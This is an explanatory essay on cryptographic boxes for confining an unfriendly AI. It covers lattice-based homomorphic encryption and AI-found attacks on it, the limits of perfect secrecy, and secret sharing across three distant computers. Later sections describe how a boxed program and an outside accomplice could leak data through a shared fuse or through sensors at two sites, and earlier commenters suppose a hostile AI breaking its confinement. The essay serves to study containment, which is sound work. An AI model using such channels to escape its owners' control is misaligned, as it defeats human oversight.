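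The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without any fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks ciphers like AES will hold up well because their designers deliberately made them messy. Public-key encryption needs a neat mathematical structure, and he argues that too few people have studied these structures, including lattices, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) called the results early but worth watching.

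Green also mentions that we might live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where ordinary ciphers work but public-key encryption is impossible. A homomorphic box would be impossible there too, even if only the key holder needed to encrypt, because publishing a list of encryptions turns a secret-key homomorphic scheme into a public-key one.

### What AI found in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with findings from unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, which most homomorphic encryption software uses.

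In the ordinary form of learning with errors, every list a is completely random. In the structured form, one random list produces several others by a fixed rule. For example, (17, 42) might be followed by (−42, 17), which wraps round to (22, 17). With a secret key of 1,000 numbers, one random list replaces 1,000 random ones, which makes the keys much smaller and the calculations much faster. But an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern linking the lists.

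The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack applies to some versions of structured learning with errors and takes quasi-polynomial time. Doubling the key size squares the attacker's work if an attack is exponential, but adds much less if it is quasi-polynomial. This could matter for a large box, because its owners would need a high security level and would normally get it with larger keys.

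At the key sizes people use now, the attack is far slower than older methods. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least 10^301 quantum operations. The machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, nevertheless expects someone to improve the attack soon. Nobody knows whether the improvements will make it practical. They may be hard to check, because the quantum computers they require don't exist, as a security engineer points out in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

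Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Owners of a box could therefore choose an unstructured scheme, though it will be even slower.

The review group also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Owners could encrypt the program with one scheme and then run that scheme's evaluation procedure under a second one, just as they run the interpreter. An accomplice would have to break both schemes. But if each scheme slows the program down by a factor of a thousand to a million, the two together slow it down by a factor of a million to a trillion.

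A suitable second scheme is also hard to find, because nearly all practical homomorphic encryption uses lattices. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, responded to the November papers by urging researchers to find other foundations for computing on encrypted data, "at least as a backup" (The Block, *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026).

### Can a human cipher hold a superintelligence?

Some commenters on Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* expected this kind of trouble in 2010. One argued that people had broken every cipher so far or expected to break it eventually, and asked whether it would be any consolation to know we had been wrong about lattices if a hostile AI took over the world. Another thought the AI would most likely work out how its owners had confined it and break the code.

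Christiano replied that a superintelligence is still subject to mathematics, and wrote that "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right". He also listed several ways he might be wrong: the proof might contain a mistake, the laws of physics might differ from what physicists expect, the problem might be easy for quantum computers, or he might have underestimated the best attack.

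He is correct, because if no feasible computation solves the problem, no intelligence can solve it by a feasible computation, however clever it is. This makes encryption different from a guard or a locked door, which a cleverer prisoner has a better chance of getting past.

The critics, though, doubted his claim that the problem is hard, and the proof can't settle that. Researchers have tried and failed to break learning with errors for about twenty years, which shows that an attack is difficult for people to find but is weaker evidence that none exists. HAWK, for example, had survived years of expert review before an AI weakened it in 60 hours.

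A proof that learning with errors is hard seems far off. Another commenter noted that secure homomorphic encryption can exist only if P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A secret key is easy to check against the public key, so if the conjecture were false, there would be an efficient way to find the secret key. One participant put the probability that secure homomorphic encryption exists at about 75%, even assuming the conjecture is true.

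Failed attacks by AI may be better evidence of a scheme's security than failed attacks by people. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that only attempts by the best AI models would make us trust cryptography more. However, a scheme that resists today's Claude might still be broken by the kind of AI that someone would want to confine.

### Perfect secrecy on a single machine

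Christiano hoped unconditionally secure schemes would exist by the time anyone needed a box, though he admitted this was probably too optimistic. The one-time pad, which is a century old, already provides this security for storing or sending a message. It XORs each bit of the message with a random key bit that is never reused. If the result is 1, the message bit could be 0 with a key bit of 1, or 1 with a key bit of 0. The two key bits are equally likely, so no amount of computing power can recover the message from the result.

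In 2023, Lysandre Terrisse proposed building a box from Min Liang's scheme, a quantum version of the one-time pad. The scheme was supposed to offer perfect secrecy and at most a threefold slowdown. Terrisse later reported that an observer could extract information about the program. He wrote to Liang about the flaw but received no reply. Liang also describes the evaluation procedure as depending on the secret key, which a box has to keep from the evaluator.

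There is a general reason to doubt schemes like this. Suppose the evaluator has a ciphertext of a hidden number from 0 to 3 and has to look up the entry at that position in a public table, which contains 7, 2, 9 and 4. Perfect secrecy means that the same ciphertext could contain any of the four numbers, each under a different key. The evaluator doesn't know which key is real, so it has to produce a result that decrypts to 7 under the first key, 2 under the next, and so on. That result must contain the whole table, which would have about a million entries if the hidden number had 20 bits.

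Computational encryption avoids this problem because only one key fits the public key, though nobody can feasibly find it. Quantum computers don't remove the limit. In 2014, Li Yu, Carlos Pérez-Delgado and Joseph Fitzsimons proved that perfectly secret quantum homomorphic encryption needs exponentially growing resources if it has to handle every computation.

### Splitting the program between three computers

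In July 2026, Terrisse proposed using several computers instead of one. Two groups of cryptographers discovered the underlying method, secure multi-party computation, in the 1980s. Each computer holds a share of every hidden value, and no single share contains any information about that value.

In a small version of this scheme, numbers wrap round at 7. To hide a value v, the owners choose a random number r from 0 to 6 and give machine x the share v + r·x, where x is 1, 2 or 3. For v = 1 and r = 4, the shares are 5, 2 and 6.

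Machine 1 holds a 5. If v were 0, r would be 5. If v were 1, r would be 4, and if v were 2, r would be 3. Every value of v fits exactly one r, and all values of r are equally likely, so the 5 reveals nothing about v. But anyone with the shares of machines 1 and 2 can recover v by doubling the first and subtracting the second: 2 × 5 − 2 = 8, which wraps round to 1.

The machines can compute on their shares. This table hides another 1 with r = 2:

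| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first value | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Shares of the second value | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the shares | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Product of the shares | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each machine adds its own two numbers to get a share of the sum. Multiplying them gives a share of the product, but these shares lie on a curve instead of a straight line, so recovering the product takes all three machines. After more multiplications, three shares wouldn't be enough.

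To get back to a straight line, the machines jointly create shares of a random number that none of them knows, such as 3. They add it to the hidden product and reveal the total, 4. They learn nothing about the product from this total. Each machine then subtracts its share of the random number from 4. If those shares are 5, 0 and 2, the new shares are 6, 4 and 2, which lie on a straight line again and hide the product, 1.

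With these two operations, the machines can run an interpreter on a fixed schedule, as the homomorphic evaluator does. Everything one machine holds or receives has the same distribution whichever program the owners run, so an accomplice who measures only that machine learns nothing, even with unlimited computing power and a permanent recording. For the same reason, Terrisse argues that the boxed program can't make the machine blow up. The chance of an explosion is exactly, rather than approximately, the same as with a harmless program.

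### What two sensors can do

This guarantee holds for each machine separately, but not for events that depend on two machines together. Suppose machines 1 and 2 share a power supply whose fuse blows only when each is processing a 5 or a 6. If the hidden value is 0, the possible pairs of shares are (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 5), so the fuse blows one time in seven. If the hidden value is 1, it never blows. The boxed program could therefore send a message through the fuse.

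An accomplice with a sensor at each of two sites can do the same thing more quietly. Repeating the message still averages out the noise, but combining two weak signals takes more repetitions. For example, suppose a hidden bit is the XOR of two shares, and each share changes the power reading at its site by 1% of the noise. Reading one share would take about 10,000 repetitions, but reading the hidden bit takes about 100 million, because the accomplice has to multiply the two readings, which gives a signal only 0.01% of the noise. Modern processors could produce that many repetitions quickly.

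The owners therefore face Lampson's problem again, because they have to prevent every leak at two of the three sites. Terrisse recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, because researchers have confirmed covert channels over 87.5 metres and suspect that others reach hundreds of metres. He also suggests Faraday cages, which block electromagnetic fields, but notes that some signals get through them. The wires need protection too, because they carry shares between the machines.

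Adding more machines makes the accomplice's task harder. With seven machines, the owners can arrange the shares so that any three reveal nothing, so the accomplice has to measure at least four. But all the machines must follow the protocol, and a virus that infected enough of them could collect the shares. Versions of the protocol that tolerate sabotage need more machines, at least four if one might be malicious.

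| | Homomorphic encryption | Three computers with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors the accomplice can use | Any number | At one site only |
| Computing power the accomplice can have | Limited | Unlimited |
| Old recordings | Readable if the scheme breaks or the key leaks | Never readable from one site; readable from two |
| What the owners have to isolate | The key holder's device from the evaluator | The three computers from each other |

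Sharing is also much faster. Terrisse ran a large pattern in the Game of Life at about one step per second, only three times slower than without protection. But he kept all three sets of shares on one computer, so the test left out the time separate computers would take to communicate. They have to exchange messages whenever they multiply, although they can do many independent multiplications in one exchange. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so for computers that far apart, communication would add at least 3.3 seconds to a chain of a million multiplications.

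Owners who don't want to rely entirely on either mathematics or distance could combine the two methods. Homomorphic evaluation is an ordinary public procedure, so three computers could carry it out on shares of the ciphertexts. An accomplice at one site would learn nothing, and an accomplice at two sites would recover only ciphertexts and still have to break the encryption. The combined system would be even slower than homomorphic encryption alone.
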